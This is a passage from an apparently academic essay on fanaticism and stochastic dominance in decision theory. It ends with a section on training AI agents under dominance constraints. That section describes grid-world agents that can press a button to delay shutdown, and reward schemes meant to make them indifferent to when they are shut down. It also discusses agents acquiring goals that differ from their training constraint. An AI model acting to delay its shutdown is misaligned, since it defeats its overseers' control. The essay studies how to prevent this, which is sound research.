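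Wilkinson next presents a dilemma for any rule that refuses to give up a sure payment v for a chance ε of any prize, however large. If the rule would give up some smaller sure payment for that chance, its rankings can change when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number. If it would not give up even the smallest sure payment, its rankings must change abruptly between probabilities that are almost equal. Wilkinson considers both results absurd.

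If a gamble must exactly dominate a sure payment to replace it, the choice changes abruptly at certainty. A 99.9999 percent chance of a fortune cannot replace a sure penny, but a certain fortune can. Bounded utilities and noise instead make the choice depend on the scale of the payoffs. With Cauchy noise of scale 100, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a vast prize can replace a sure 0.1 but not a sure 1. Since the abrupt change is a form of paralysis, a usable rule probably has to depend on scale.

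Other arguments concern events that the choice cannot affect. Suppose a gamble pays 4 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the alternative is a sure 1. In an example adapted from Kosonen's essay, a distant planet receives 0 if the gamble would win, and 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability if it would lose.

| Total for both places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sure 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
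| With the gamble | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The gamble now first-order dominates the alternative. For any probability of winning, a similar background makes the gamble dominant if the prize is large enough. So anyone who accepts dominance and thinks that the distant planet should not affect the choice must take long shots.

Wilkinson uses independent noise to make a related objection. Suppose someone prefers a sure value v to a probability ε of any prize, however large. If their uncertainty about the value of events in the ancient Indus Valley has a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least v/ε, a large enough prize makes the long shot dominant. Years of archaeology could remove that uncertainty, but whatever the research found, the person would again consider the long shot no better than the sure v. It seems irrational to accept the gamble now while knowing that any finding would remove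 the reason for it.

(The essay reuses its planet example for this argument, but the example does not fit. Learning that the planet received 0 would reveal that the gamble wins, which is a good reason to take it. The argument needs a background that is independent of the gamble.)

Russell replies that the general principles behind these arguments conflict with dominance or with fanaticism itself. The first principle, separability, is that unaffected distant prospects never change a ranking. Let W have value 2ⁿ, where n is the number of coin tosses until the first heads, and let X and Y each have the same distribution as W − 1. W dominates both, so by separability two copies of W are better than X and Y together. But an extra coin toss can decide which of X and Y has value 1 and which has value 2W − 1. Their total is then always 2W, the same as two copies of W.

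The principle behind the Indus Valley objection, which Russell calls Negative Reflection, is that one option is not better than another if there is some question whose answer, whatever it turned out to be, would leave the first option no better. Fanaticism and dominance together also violate this principle. A fanatic prefers W, a lottery with an infinite mean, to any finite payoff. A second lottery that pays one more than an independent copy of W dominates W, so it is better by dominance. Yet whatever the second lottery's result, a fanatic who learned it would rather have W.

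Kosonen's essay turns this preference into a money pump. The fanatic starts with the better lottery and knows that, once they see its result, they would pay $100 to exchange it for W. They therefore pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although they could have kept the lottery for free by declining both offers.

These replies do not settle the question. Restricting separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes makes it consistent with dominance, but the restricted principle still supports fanaticism. Russell finds it hard to see why anyone would accept only the restricted version, but does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The essay notes that a version limited to independent prospects is also consistent with dominance and leads to fanaticism.

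The alternatives have further problems. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) argues that if total value is a sum over individuals, bounded theories prescribe some options that are better for no one and worse for some people. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends views that reject fanaticism and argues that the more general difficulties for these views also arise for fanatics.

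Tarsney now favors allowing incomplete preferences, under which people may take long shots or refuse them. But Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that incomplete preferences bring the independence axiom into conflict with the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second.

An engineer can avoid the Indus Valley objection by adding noise only inside the constraint, where no research can remove it. But this artificial noise lacks Tarsney's justification, which depends on the agent's real uncertainty, so the engineer has to defend the noise's scale by the behavior it produces.

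### From a training constraint to an agent's preferences

Training adds problems whichever rule is used. As the earlier sample-size calculation showed, one-in-a-billion events are too rare to appear in a realistic number of runs, so the agent gets almost no feedback on how it responds to them. If someone describes a gamble with odds that small, the agent's response depends on how it generalizes from more ordinary choices.

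A dominance constraint also allows a new policy to keep the reference policy's faults. If the reference ends with 0 in half of its runs and 2 in the rest, a new policy can secure 2 in half of its runs, gamble everything in the other half, and still dominate the reference. The constraint used in training may be even weaker. RAD's, for example, does not limit how much the worst outcomes deteriorate.

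Perfect compliance during training does not show what the agent has learned. In the example of the safe and risky assets, one implied utility function had slope 2 below 1 and slope 1 above it. An agent that acquired this function as its own goal could choose the same portfolio as one that had acquired the constraint, so training on that problem alone could not distinguish them. But if offered a sure 1 or a one-in-a-billion chance of V, the first agent would take the gamble once V exceeded about two billion, twice the prize a risk-neutral agent would require. The second, with a sure 1 as its benchmark, would refuse the gamble however large V was.

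Limited evidence that rewards can produce unusual patterns of preference comes from a proposal to make agents indifferent to when people shut them down. The proposal does this by giving agents no preference between runs of different lengths. According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, it relies on a principle under which, roughly, the agent does not mind shifting probability between runs that end at different times.

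*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley et al., 2024) tests a reward function on agents that move around small grids, collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. The agents received a smaller reward for collecting coins if they had already chosen the same run length earlier in a series. They learned to choose between run lengths at random and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose.

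A dominance constraint likewise depends on many runs, because no single run shows whether a distribution dominates a benchmark. The experiment suggests that training can instill a pattern of choice that ordinary reward maximization would not produce. But the agents were very simple, and the grids involved no tiny probabilities or enormous prizes. Choosing at random in a familiar grid is also weak evidence of a lasting lack of preference. A more direct test would train an agent under a dominance constraint with moderate risks, then test it on choices involving long shots and rare disasters it had never encountered.
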